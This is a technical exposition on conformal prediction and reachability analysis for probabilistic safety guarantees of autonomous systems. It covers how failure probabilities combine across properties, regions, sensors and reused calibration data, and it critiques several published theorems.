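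For some systems, a safety guarantee without a time limit would be false. Suppose a vehicle has a one-in-a-million chance of brake failure at every step, independently of the past. The chance of at least one failure is 0.005% over 50 steps, but 95% over 83 hours of driving. To claim safety for all time, engineers have to assume that such failures cannot happen, as Knuth and colleagues do when they treat their estimated error limit as if it could never be exceeded.

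## Several properties, regions and sources of error

The 95% claim about the vehicle depends on one event, that the new run's residual stays within the threshold. Engineers usually want to check other properties of a run besides whether the vehicle hits a wall. They may also divide the starting states into regions with separate thresholds, or need to allow for other errors, such as sensor error. Only some of these additions use up part of the permitted failure probability.

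### Many properties of one tube

With a threshold of 1.3 m, the top of the vehicle's inflated tube is at 3.84 m after one second, so the vehicle stays below 4 m until then. The bottom of the tube is at 6.01 m at step 50, so the vehicle gets at least 6 m down the line. These two statements and the one about the wall are true of every run that stays inside the tube, so all three hold together with probability at least 95%. The same would go for any number of properties that hold for every run inside the tube. The engineers can choose a property after computing the tube, because whether a run stays inside the tube does not depend on the property.

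If they applied the union bound to ten properties anyway, each would get an allowance of 0.5%. A finite threshold at that level needs at least 199 calibration runs, and they have only 100. They would wrongly conclude that they couldn't prove any of the properties, even though one tube already proves all ten.

The engineers do have to divide the allowed failure probability when properties rest on separate bounds. For example, if the brakes must also stay below a certain temperature, the engineers might calibrate a second threshold for the error of a temperature model. A run can exceed either threshold without exceeding the other. If each bound has a failure probability of 5%, the engineers can claim only 90% for both properties together.

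With 100 runs per bound, a new run exceeds the k-th largest residual with probability k/101, and a 95% claim allows these probabilities to total at most 5/101 across all bounds. The engineers could use the third-largest residual for position and the second-largest for temperature, or they could use the largest residual for each of five bounds. A sixth bound would raise the total to 5.9%, and ten would again need 199 runs each. If the engineers recorded position and temperature in the same runs, they could combine both errors into one weighted maximum and would then need only one bound.

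*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a single event for requirements with many parts. It expresses the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. A formula consists of simple comparisons, such as "the height is at most 1.5 m", combined using words like "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". The robustness of a formula on a run is a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For "the height is always at most 1.5 m", the robustness is the smallest value of 1.5 m minus the height during the run.

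The method takes a tube that, with confidence 1 − β, contains a new run with probability at least 1 − ε. It then works as follows:

1. For each comparison and each time step, find the smallest and largest robustness that any state in the tube can give.
2. Combine these intervals according to the formula. "And" and "always" take minima, while "or" and "eventually" take maxima.
3. If the final interval lies above zero, every run in the tube satisfies the formula. If it lies below zero, every run in the tube violates it. If it contains zero, the tube does not settle the question.

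If a run stays inside the tube, its robustness lies inside the final interval. The interval therefore has the same ε and β as the tube, however long the formula is.

In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to stay below 1.5 m, stay above 0.85 m after the first second, and never move fast and rotate fast at the same time. Krasowski and colleagues built the tube from 1,500 runs and tested it on another 1,500, which gave ε = 9.12% with β = 10⁻⁹. The robustness interval, 0.035 to 0.131, was entirely positive, so at least 90.88% of new runs satisfy the whole formula.

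Calibrating the robustness directly, without a tube, gave a narrower interval, 0.063 to 0.120, and a failure probability of only 2.22%. But the tube can be reused when the formula changes. Evaluating a new formula on the same tube takes 0.4 seconds, while the direct method took 6.6 seconds, mostly to simulate new runs. The tube's 9.12% is also very conservative. In a further 150,000 simulated runs, the robustness never left the tube's interval.

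In an example from the same paper, splitting weakened the guarantee. The lower end of the robustness interval came from the set at 2.75 seconds and the upper end from the set at 2.5 seconds. Krasowski and colleagues tried using only those two sets, each with its own failure probability. The sum was 6.29% + 7.48% = 13.77%, compared with 9.12% for the whole tube, and β doubled. The calculation also assumes that the two ends of the true robustness range come from those same two moments.

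A tube's failure probability covers many formulas evaluated on one run, but it does not cover many predictions jointly. In the second example, a ship monitors another ship during an encounter. At each time step, the monitor moves and rotates a precomputed tube to match the other ship's current position and evaluates a formula, so each evaluation concerns a new prediction. The tube's failure probability of 4.12% applies to a single prediction, while the encounters lasted more than 140 steps.

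### Dividing the initial set

A smaller set of starting states gives a tighter tube, and a model can be more accurate on it. Suppose the vehicle's engineers divide their box at 2.4 m/s, record 100 runs in each half, and set a separate 5% threshold for each. A new run starts in only one half, so only one threshold matters to it. If p is the probability of a slow start, then

P(the run exceeds its threshold) ≤ p × 5% + (1 − p) × 5% = 5%.

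The engineers do not have to divide α or know p. The claim still holds if the frequency of fast starts changes, provided that the distribution within each half stays the same. This partly fixes a weakness of the single threshold, which could fail in every run from the fast corner. However, the engineers need 100 runs for each half instead of 100 in total.

Failures do add up if the engineers want every region's threshold to be adequate at once. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng and colleagues took 60 runs per region and used the third-largest score. For independent runs with continuous scores, the binomial formula for realised coverage gives

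0.95⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ + 1,770 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 41.7%

as the probability that a region's coverage is below 95% (our calculation). The pendulum had 64 regions, so one would expect about 27 of them to have thresholds that are too low. The chance that all 64 are adequate is about one in 10¹⁵.

Regional thresholds at level α do not support the paper's Theorem 3, which states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the whole set of starts that the method declares safe is truly safe. For a run with a random start, too little coverage in some regions and too much in others average out, but the theorem covers all regions together.

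To be 95% confident in all 64 thresholds, the engineers would divide δ by 64. Each region would then need 140 runs, with the largest score as its threshold, for a total of 8,960 runs instead of 3,840. With 625 regions, as in the cartpole task, each would need 184 runs. The number of runs per region grows slowly because only δ is divided. The engineers had to divide α too for the 50 time steps of a run, because a run passes through every time step but starts in only one region.

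### Error bounds that depend on the state

A run that starts in one region may later cross several others, which matters if the error bound depends on the system's state at each moment. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a bound for systems with known equations of motion and a known controller, where a neural network estimates the state from camera images. The only unknown is the network's error, which can vary a lot with the state, for example because images blur more at high speed.

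They divide the state space into M regions. For each calibration run and each region, the score is the largest perception error while the run is in that region. The threshold for a region is the conformal bound on these scores at level α/M. The union bound then gives

P(the error exceeds the local threshold at some step) ≤ M × α/M = α.

On the remaining runs, the error never exceeds the threshold for the region the system is in. The reachability tool Verisig computes a tube of the states possible under these per-region thresholds, and the tube contains every such run.

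With 1,500 calibration runs and a 95% target, a single bound for all states would be the 75th-largest score. With seven regions, each bound is the tenth-largest score in its region, if every run visits every region (our calculation). Dividing the state space therefore helps only if the error is much smaller in some regions than in others.

This was the case in Waite and colleagues' test, where a simulated car had to climb a hill within 90 steps, using blurred images that the network had not been trained on. The table gives the size of the largest reachable set during the run. The time-based bounds use Cleaveland and colleagues' weighted maximum, which does not require dividing α.

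| Bound on the perception error | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Time-based bounds | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Two optimised regions | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 9,745 s |

Seven well-placed regions halved the set compared with time-based bounds, despite the union bound. Placement mattered as much as the number of regions, as five regions of equal size gave a set of 0.520, more than twice the 0.230 from four. Waite and colleagues place the boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many random candidates. It searches for boundaries that give small thresholds in places that runs pass through often and early, because early errors have more time to grow.

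The extra computing time comes from runs in which the computed set reaches a boundary between regions. If the set overlaps two regions, the reachability tool has to follow each part separately, and the number of branches can multiply.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extend the method in two ways. They let each region have its own allowance αᵢ, as long as the allowances add up to α. The genetic algorithm chooses the regions and allowances using runs set aside for that purpose. It can give a larger allowance to a region with large errors, where this lowers the threshold a lot, and a smaller one to a region where this makes little difference. They also merge similar branches during the reachability computation, which makes the reachable sets larger but leaves the probability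 unchanged.

On the hill-climbing car, the best result with seven regions was a total set size of 4.36 over the 90 steps, compared with 5.51 for the best time-based bounds, but it took 256 hours instead of 48. The flexible allowances reduced the total only from 6.07 to 6.02 with three regions and made no difference with seven.

In a second study, a model racing car used laser measurements to take a corner. State-dependent bounds barely reduced the total area of the reachable sets, from 2.469 to 2.456 m². The verified distance to the nearest wall was about 21 cm with these bounds and 20 cm with the best time-based bounds. The gain depends on how strongly the error varies with the state.

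Coverage above the 95% target indicates how loose the union bound was. On the hill-climbing car, between 94.7% and 96.1% of test runs stayed within the state-dependent error bounds, so runs that exceeded the threshold in one region apparently seldom exceeded it in another. On the racing car, coverage was higher, at 96.6% to 97.7%, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the union bound is the likely reason. As future work, they propose replacing it with a weighted maximum over regions.

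### Sensor errors and sampled tubes

Huang and colleagues allow for noisy sensors by enlarging the initial and final sets by a limit that each reading exceeds with probability at most α_v. With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration runs, a new run then stays inside the sets with probability at least

1 − α − (N + 1)α_v.

The five-step experiment allocated 4% to the residual and 1% to the six readings. With 100 calibration runs, this changed the threshold from the second-largest score to the largest. The experiment used three noise distributions with the same variance, and the required limit was 0.0020 for uniform noise, 0.0041 for normal noise and 0.0078 for a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. All test runs stayed inside the sets.

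The vehicle can pass or fail depending on how the engineers divide the allowance (our calculations). Suppose they want a 95% guarantee with 95% confidence. The vehicle's position sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and its speed sensor is exact. The largest calibration residual is 1.7 m and the second-largest is 1.6 m.

- If they give 1% to the sensor, each of the 51 readings may exceed its limit with probability 0.0196%, and the limit is 7.4 cm. The remaining 4% requires the largest residual. The tube ends at 8.2 + 1.7 + 2 × 0.074 = 10.05 m, past the wall.
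- If they give 0.3% to the sensor, the limit rises only to 8.0 cm. The remaining 4.7% is enough for the second-largest residual. The tube ends at 8.2 + 1.6 + 2 × 0.080 = 9.96 m, just short of the wall.

The sensor limit changes slowly with its allowance, while the threshold jumps from one residual to the next. For a given allowance, the rank of the required residual depends only on the number of runs, so the engineers can and should decide how to divide the total allowance before they look at the residuals.

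The model's tube may itself be statistical. GoTube, one of the tools that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared, samples trajectories of the model and returns a tube that contains all the model's trajectories with a chosen confidence, say 99%. The remaining 1% is the chance that the samples were unrepresentative and the tube misses some trajectories. Because the same error would persist in every later run, this 1% should be added to δ. If the engineers use GoTube and allow δ = 5% for calibration, they can claim with 94% confidence that at least 95% of later runs stay inside.

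A tube like the one in *pacSTL* gives a weaker guarantee, since it covers one random trajectory and not all of them. If engineers built such a tube for the model's predictions, its ε would count toward α and its β toward δ. In general, α includes failures that can happen anew in each run, and δ includes failures that happen once and then persist.

| What can go wrong | When chance decides it | Counts against |
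|---|---|---|
| The residual exceeds the threshold | In each run | α |
| A sensor reading exceeds its limit | In each run | α |
| The run starts outside the box | In each run | α |
| The calibration runs give too low a threshold | Once | δ |
| A sampled tube misses some model trajectories | Once | δ |

A marginal guarantee averages over all sources of randomness, so the failure probabilities are all subtracted from 100%. With α = 5% and GoTube's 1%, the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 94%.

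### Counting the starts that pass

A system may be safe from some starting states and not from others. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* estimates the overall probability of a safe run in such cases. The method draws N random starts, predicts a run from each, and puts a conformal error bound around each prediction. It then counts the starts whose tube avoids all unsafe states. If V is the set of these verified starts, the paper's Theorem 1 states that

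P(safe run) ≥ (|V|/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

The square root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sampled share is likely to be from the true one. For N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this term subtracts 3.0 percentage points.

The factor 1 − α requires coverage at every fixed starting state, meaning that the error bound holds with probability 1 − α from each one. The theorem as printed instead requires the tube from every fixed start to avoid the unsafe states with probability 1 − α. That condition would make counting the verified starts almost pointless, and the argument needs coverage. But calibration gives coverage only on average over starts, and no useful method can guarantee it at every start for all distributions.

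With average coverage, multiplying can give too high a number. Consider a vehicle with two equally common kinds of start and a threshold of 0.6 m:

- From a slow start, the model predicts that the vehicle reaches 8 m. The tube ends at 8.6 m, so these starts are verified. But in one slow run out of five the brakes fail, and the vehicle hits the wall at 10 m.
- From a fast start, the model predicts 9.7 m. The tube ends at 10.3 m, so these starts are not verified. Every fast run overshoots its prediction by 0.4 m and hits the wall, while staying inside its tube.

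A tenth of all runs leave their tubes, so coverage is exactly 90% and α = 0.1. Half of the starts are verified, so the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. But the only safe runs are four fifths of the slow ones, which make up 0.40 of all runs.

The coverage failures all fell on verified starts, which average coverage does not rule out. Wherever the failures fall, a run is safe with probability at least x − α, where x is the true share of verified starts. Here that is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40. For the same reason, if an operator lets the vehicle leave only from verified starts, the failure rate among those runs can be as high as α/x, here 20%.

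The factor 1 − δ is a separate mistake. The probability of a safe run is a fixed number for a given controller, while the share |V|/N depends on which starts were drawn. Suppose that only half of all starts are verified and no run from the other half is safe. A sample of 2,000 could, with extraordinary luck, contain only verified starts. The formula would then give 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 82.9%, when the truth is at most 50%. Multiplying by 0.95 lowers the figure slightly but does not make it true for that sample. δ is the probability of drawing a misleading sample, so it has to stand outside the inequality. For an error bound whose realised coverage is at least 1 − α, the correct statement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled starts,

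P(safe run) ≥ |V|/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) − α.

By our calculations, the two errors partly cancel at the settings used in the paper's experiments (α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 2,000 starts). If every sampled start is verified, the printed formula gives 82.9% and the corrected one 87.0%. If 53% are verified, the printed formula gives 42.7% and the corrected one 40.0%. The printed formula gives the higher figure only when fewer than about 72% of the starts are verified.

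Coverage also varies with the calibration draw, so the draw needs its own allowance. The paper used 1,000 calibration runs, and one version used 100 of them to choose weights. With the other 900, the realised coverage falls below 88.3% in one draw out of twenty. Allowing for this means subtracting 11.7 percentage points instead of 10 and claiming 90% confidence instead of 95%.

The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane and flying a drone around obstacles. The method, ReCORS, trains the controller to earn rewards and have verifiable tubes at the same time. On the pole-balancing task, it kept a high verified probability through at least 50 steps, while none of five other training methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. On some drone tasks, other controllers could be verified for about as long, but only because they had learned to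 barely move the drone. Calculating the error bounds with the union bound and with the weighted maximum gave mostly the same results, though the union bound did better on one drone task.

Simulation alone can give a much stronger bound on the probability of a safe run. If the runs from all 2,000 starts were safe, an ordinary confidence interval would put that probability at 99.85% or more, with 95% confidence. The tubes are still useful for checking a start before the run begins, and ReCORS uses them during training to steer the controller towards behaviour that it can verify.

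## Using the same calibration data more than once

The guarantees for the vehicle assume that the engineers choose the model, the score and the level before they look at the 100 calibration runs. Runs are expensive, so the engineers may also want to use the same 100 for tasks such as setting the score weights, comparing models or deciding which percentage to report. Some of these uses invalidate the guarantee, while others only mean that it requires more runs.

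### Fitting weights or a model on the calibration runs

Suppose the engineers want a score that treats all 50 steps alike. They divide a run's error at each step by the largest error among the 100 calibration runs at that step, and take the largest of these ratios as the run's score. The highest calibration score is then exactly 1. If they use 1 as the threshold, a new run exceeds it whenever its error at any step is larger than all 100 calibration errors at that step. As with 50 separate thresholds, the probability of this can reach 49.5%, and it is 39% if the steps are independent (our calculation). The ordinary rule would give a probability of at most 1/101, but it does not apply here. The engineers set the scale using the calibration runs but not the new run, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank.

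The remedy is to compute the weights and the threshold on separate runs. Hashemi and colleagues did this in 2024 with three separate data sets. For the quadcopter with a 99.99% target, they trained the model and the first weights on 40,000 runs, tightened the weights on 2,000 new ones, and set the threshold with another 20,000.

The third set was necessary because a threshold taken from those 2,000 runs could have been too low for many new ones. Tightening the weights leaves the scores of the 2,000 runs unchanged but can raise the score of a new run. This happens if, in any of the 1,200 components, the ratio of the new run's error to its old score is larger than in all 2,000 runs. The probability of that could be as high as 1,200/2,001, or 60% (our calculation).

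Fitting the whole model on the calibration runs has the same effect, usually a stronger one. Full conformal prediction allows this because it restores the symmetry by training on all the data, including the new point, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. Since the new run's outcome is not yet known, the engineers would have to take every possible outcome, add it to the 100 runs, refit the model, and keep the outcome if its residual is not among the five largest of the 101. Each refit gives a different model that would need its own reachable tube, so this is hardly practical here.

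### Choosing the level after counting violations

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) checks safe sets computed by DeepReach, a tool that uses a neural network to approximate the set of starting states from which a controller can keep a system safe. The equations of motion are known, and the uncertainty comes from the network. One example has three cars with nine state variables in total, too many for the usual computation on a grid.

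Lin and Bansal draw N random starting states from the set that the network labels safe, simulate each one with the learned controller, and count the k runs that end in a collision. They then apply split conformal prediction with α = (k+1)/(N+1). Dietrich and colleagues point out that this is incorrect, because α has to be fixed in advance and k is known only after the simulations. Coppola and Mazo make the same objection to three methods, including this one.

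Each possible count from 0 to N gives a level with its own conformal statement, and each statement is false for up to a share β of the sample draws. These draws can differ from one statement to another, so someone who uses the data to choose which statement to quote might quote a false one in up to a share (N+1)β of the draws.

Dietrich and colleagues repair the argument with a union bound over the counts. For K samples, they allow each of the K+1 statements a failure probability of β/(K+1), so all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − β. They measured the effect of this correction on the Duffing oscillator, a standard chaotic system, with β = 10⁻⁹ and 50 trials. The table gives the average upper bound on the probability that a new state falls outside the set.

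| Samples | Holdout method | Conformal prediction with union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The repaired bound is 24% higher with 1,500 samples and 15% higher with 15,000, but it also holds for sets whose threshold the user adjusts to match the count.

Lin and Bansal did not need that freedom to verify a set they had already fixed, and for such a set their numbers are right. Their final formula takes the smallest ε that satisfies

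Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, k,

which is the same as the holdout bound. It has a direct proof. Let p be the true probability of a collision. The bound is below p only if the count k is so low that a count of k or less has probability below β. Such low counts together have probability below β, so the bound is wrong in less than a share β of the draws. No conformal prediction is involved, only an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion.

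In one of Lin and Bansal's examples, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated starts were unsafe. They conclude with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. Applying the union bound over all 3.7 million counts would lower that figure only to 99.976% (our calculation).

They also search for a larger safe set by lowering the cutoff on the network's output. In the three-car example, accepting 99.974% safety instead of 99.999% raised the volume of the safe set from 0.56 to 0.81. Picking a cutoff by its test result also reuses the data, but this barely weakens the guarantee here because they use β = 10⁻¹⁶. If they had tried a million cutoffs from a list fixed beforehand, the probability that any of the bounds was wrong would still be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

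Their method for improving the network also uses separate data for each step. They retrain the network on simulated outcomes, choose the best version on a separate validation set, and only then draw samples to verify it. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, the method raised the verified volume from zero to 0.19.

The vehicle's engineers can legitimately use a count in the same way. Before looking at any calibration run, they know that the wall and the model's tube leave a tolerance of 10 − 8.2 = 1.8 m for the residual. The largest of the 100 residuals is 1.7 m, so none exceeds the tolerance. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new run's residual exceeds it is therefore at most 2.95%. Counting the runs that reach the wall would give the same figure, but this bound concerns the model's error, so it is more likely to remain valid if the starting states change.

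### Retraining until the proof succeeds

Suppose the first model's inflated tube reaches the wall. The engineers train another network, compute its tube, measure its residuals on the same 100 calibration runs, and continue until one of 20 networks has an inflated tube that clears the wall. Although they never train on the calibration runs, that tube may clear the wall because the network's residuals happen to be unusually small on those runs.

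Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, explain why the ranking argument fails. The choice of model depends on the calibration points but not on the new point, so once the choice is known, the points are no longer exchangeable. Liang et al. quote a lower bound on coverage when this problem is ignored, in which the loss of coverage grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, divided by √n. For 20 models, 100 runs and a 95% target, the bound guarantees only 79% coverage (our calculation).

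*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example with K prediction methods. For each new prediction, one method picked at random returns the empty set, and the others return the set of all outcomes. Each method misses the true outcome only 1/K of the time, but the smallest of the K sets always misses it because that set is empty.

One way to apply a union bound to the 20 models is to divide α equally among them, so that each model's threshold has a marginal failure probability of 0.25%. This requires at least 399 runs. With 100 runs, even using each model's largest residual as its threshold gives a total failure bound of 20/101, or 19.8%, so the engineers can't get a finite 95% bound this way.

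The other is to keep α at 5% for each model and divide δ. If the engineers use the largest residual for each model, they need 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05/20, which gives n = 117. All 20 thresholds are then adequate with 95% confidence, including the one they choose. As with regions of starting states, they don't have to divide α, because a new run is compared with only one model and its outcome doesn't affect which one. With their 100 runs, they could compare up to eight models.

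| Candidate models | Runs needed if α is divided | Runs needed if δ is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 59 |
| 20 | 399 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 19,999 | 194 |

If the engineers divide α, the number of runs needed grows as 1/α, because rarer errors take more runs to show up. Dividing δ keeps the allowed error rate at one run in twenty and raises only the required confidence. Each additional run multiplies the remaining doubt by 0.95, so the number of runs needed grows as log(1/δ). Dividing δ takes fewer runs even for someone who wants only a marginal guarantee. With α = 4% and δ = 1%, the total failure probability is at most 5%, and 187 runs are enough for 20 models (our calculations).

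These figures assume that the list of 20 models doesn't depend on the calibration runs. This holds if the engineers learn only that a proof failed, and then train the next network on their list. If they also see how large the threshold was, they may change the next network in response, which makes it depend on the data. If they read the threshold as one of ten values after each attempt, about 10¹⁹ different networks could arise over 20 attempts. Dividing δ by that number raises the requirement to 914 runs (our calculation), which is still feasible. But if they study individual calibration runs to find out where the model went wrong, they are in effect fitting the model to those runs, and the possible networks can't be counted this way.

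Three other methods allow selection:

- The engineers can split the runs once more, using 41 to choose a model and the other 59 to calibrate it. This is the simplest method, and it works however they make the choice, but if the chosen model then fails, they cannot go back and try another on the same 59 runs.
- They can choose partly at random. For each of the 20 models, they inflate the tube by the largest of the 100 residuals. They then draw one of the four best tubes by lot. No model has more than a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so the failure probability is at most 20 × 1/4 × 1/101, or 4.95%. Hegazy and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The engineers must accept the draw, because drawing again until they like the result would undo the guarantee.
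- They can include the new run in the selection, as Liang and colleagues do in a method called ModSel-CP. For each possible outcome of the new run, the method asks which model would have won if that outcome had been in the data. Suppose the winner on the 100 runs is the model with the smallest threshold, 1.3 m. The engineers also have to consider every model whose sixth-largest residual is at most 1.3 m, because one more run could have made it the winner. With probability at least 95%, the new run stays within 1.3 m of at least one of these models' predictions. They would therefore have to verify all of these models and combine their inflated tubes. The guarantee is marginal.

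*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) uses the same idea to choose between score functions. Its method selects the score function whose coverage at the new starting point should be closest to the average, and still keeps the marginal guarantee.

### What reuse cannot spoil

One claim remains valid even after careless reuse of the calibration data, namely the 95% bound on how far the vehicle gets. In each calibration run, the vehicle's farthest position is at most the top of the model's tube plus that run's residual. So the top of the tube plus the fifth-largest residual is never lower than the fifth-farthest position in the 100 runs, for any model with a sound tube, however the engineers fitted or chose it. A new run goes beyond that fifth-farthest position with probability at most 5/101, so the probability that it exceeds the bound is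 also just under 5% at most.

If a network has memorised all 100 calibration runs, its residuals are zero, so q is zero, which is worthless as a bound on the error for new runs. But those runs all start in the box, so the network's tube contains all 100 recorded runs, and its top is at least as high as the farthest of them.

The argument works for a single quantity that the engineers fix in advance, such as the farthest position. It does not cover the claim that the run stays inside the tube at all 50 steps, or the bound on the residual, which lets that claim carry over when the starting states change.

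### Selecting by the proof's verdict

Engineers report a safety claim when the proof succeeds and go back to work when it fails. So the failure probability that matters to a reader is the one among successful proofs. The marginal guarantee does not bound it. It says that

P(the proof succeeds and the new run violates the claim) ≤ α.

If the proof succeeds for only 10% of calibration draws, a joint probability of 5% allows violations in half of those cases.

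The marginal guarantee can hold even if the vehicle hits the wall every time the proof succeeds. Suppose an archive contains exactly 101 runs, of which five hit the wall with residuals above 1.8 m and the other 96 have residuals of at most 1.2 m. The engineers draw 100 runs at random for calibration, use the fifth-largest residual as the threshold, and make their claim about the remaining run. If that run is harmless, all five bad runs are in the calibration set, so the threshold is above 1.8 m and the proof fails. If the remaining run is one of the bad five, the calibration set contains only four bad runs, so the threshold is at most 1.2 m. The proof then succeeds, and the engineers announce that the vehicle stops short of the wall when it actually hits it. This happens in 5 of the 101 possible draws, which is in line with the marginal guarantee.

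With independent runs the effect is much milder, because the new run doesn't depend on which runs the engineers drew for calibration. The proof succeeds if at most four of the 100 residuals exceed 1.8 m. This happens in 10% of draws if each run's residual exceeds 1.8 m with probability 7.8% (our calculation). The new run then violates the 1.8 m bound with probability 7.8% whether or not the proof succeeded, which is more than 5% but far below 50%.

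The calibration-conditional guarantee has a similar gap. It limits how often an inadequate design passes, but not the share of passing designs that are inadequate. Suppose 1,000 teams each have a vehicle whose residual exceeds the tolerance in 6% of runs, and each uses the second-largest of 100 residuals as its threshold. About 15 teams will complete their proof, and all 15 will be wrong to claim that the residual stays within the tolerance in 95% of runs. If the residuals exceeded the tolerance in 10% of runs, fewer than one team in 1,000 would succeed. The inadequate designs that pass are therefore mostly those that narrowly miss the target.

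A team can check its result with new runs after the proof has succeeded. If none of 59 new runs has a residual above 1.8 m, those runs alone support the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of runs have a residual of at most 1.8 m, however the team got its first result. Of the 15 teams above, on average fewer than one would pass this second test. But the 95% confidence no longer holds if a team repeats the second test until it passes.

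### One calibration set for many later runs

The engineers will use one threshold for every later run, so an unlucky calibration draw affects all of them. With the fifth-largest residual as the threshold, about five of the next 100 runs exceed it on average. The average would be the same if each run had its own calibration set, but the probability of ten or more exceedances would be 2.6% instead of 8.2% (our calculations). The calibration-conditional guarantee limits the risk from an unlucky draw.

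That guarantee still requires the engineers to decide beforehand which residual to use, for example the second-largest. If they want to look at the residuals first, they need a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, such as the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n) at every threshold. This margin is the same as in Vovk's simpler bound, and equals 12.2 percentage points for 100 runs and δ = 0.05. Even if the engineers then pick a threshold that no calibration run exceeded, they can claim only that at most 12.2% of later runs will exceed it. To claim 5%, they would need 600 runs.

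The union bound over counts that Dietrich and colleagues use also covers all thresholds. With 100 runs, it bounds the probability of exceeding a threshold at 7.3% if no run exceeded it and 14.8% if four did, compared with 12.2% and 16.2% from the inequality. A 5% claim requires 158 runs, none of which exceeds the threshold (our calculations). The inequality adds the same margin at every threshold, so it is tighter near the middle of the residuals but looser near the largest ones, which safety claims use.

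Learn Then Test, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and others, often avoids this drawback. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the failure rate is above α, correcting for the number of tests. The engineers may use any setting for which it rejects this hypothesis. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* applies the method to 2,000 candidate thresholds at each time step and takes the smallest one that passes.

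The paper needs no correction for testing 2,000 candidate thresholds, because raising a threshold can only lower the failure rate. If any inadequate threshold passes, the highest inadequate one passes too, so only that one test has to be reliable. For the same reason, the paper can safely take the range of candidates from the calibration scores. For the vehicle, the method with an exact binomial test gives the second-largest residual, the same 1.6 m as before.

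The correction for time steps remains, and it can require a lot of calibration data. In its largest experiment, a chemical reaction model with 8,192 state variables, the paper used 10,000 simulated runs, 2,000 of them for calibration. It set α = 0.1% and divided δ = 0.2 among 50 steps. By our calculation, each step then needs at least 5,519 calibration runs before any threshold can pass, so the theorem cannot supply the guarantee with 2,000. In the paper's repeated tests, the miss rate was still below 0.1% in 491 of 500 splits.

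Learn Then Test can also handle the 20 models without dividing δ, if the engineers rank the models before they look at the calibration runs. They test the models in that order, each at the full 5%, and must stop at the first failure. They may use any model that passed. A mistake would require the first inadequate model on the list to pass, which is again a single test, so the chance of a mistake is at most 5%. Retraining until the proof succeeds is the opposite procedure, because it continues after each failure. Testing in order helps most if the engineers can guess which models are good and rank those first.

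The table compares the minimum number of runs for a claim of 95% coverage with 95% confidence (our calculations).

| What the engineers decide after seeing the residuals | Method | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One threshold, rank fixed in advance | 59 |
| Which of 20 models to use | Further split | 59, plus those used to choose |
| Which of 20 models to use | Dividing δ by 20 | 117 |
| Which of the models that passed to use | Testing in a fixed order | 59 |
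| Which threshold to use | Union bound over counts | 158 |
| Which threshold to use | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 600 |

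## How the combined claim comes to be read as a proof

Using the second-largest residual, 1.6 m, as their threshold, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of later runs stay below 9.8 m. People shorten this claim because it is long. Without the words "at least 95% of", it becomes "with 95% confidence, later runs stay below 9.8 m", which sounds like a claim about every run. The engineers have no evidence for that, and at least one published paper makes the same kind of claim in its theorems.

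### One random run, or every run

Calibration supports a statement about one random run:

P(a new run stays in the inflated tube) ≥ 1 − α.

The misreading is a statement about all possible runs together:

P(every run that starts in the box stays in the inflated tube) ≥ 1 − α.

Logicians call this a swap of quantifiers. The second statement implies the first, but not vice versa. In a raffle with 20 tickets and one prize, each ticket loses with probability 95%, but the probability that all of them lose is zero.

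The engineers can see from their own calibration runs that 1.3 m does not bound the error of every run. It is the fifth-largest residual, so four of the 100 runs had larger errors. Those four may still have stayed inside the tube, but the threshold is no reason to expect every run to stay inside it.

### The theorems in *Bridging Dimensions*

Geng and colleagues verify image-based controllers by analyzing smaller controllers that imitate them. They want to show that the system ends in its goal set from every starting state in a given region. They define the region's discrepancy as the least upper bound, over all these starting states, on the distance between the real trajectory and the imitated one. If they knew this number, they could inflate the imitation's reachable tube by it and contain every real run from the region with certainty.

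They explain that computing it is impractical because it would require solving an optimisation problem over images. They therefore replace it with a conformal threshold, the third-largest distance in 60 sampled runs. This threshold bounds the distance for one random start with probability 95%. Their Theorem 1 nevertheless keeps the conclusion drawn from the original quantity, that the inflated tube contains the whole reachable tube of the image-controlled system with probability at least 1 − α.

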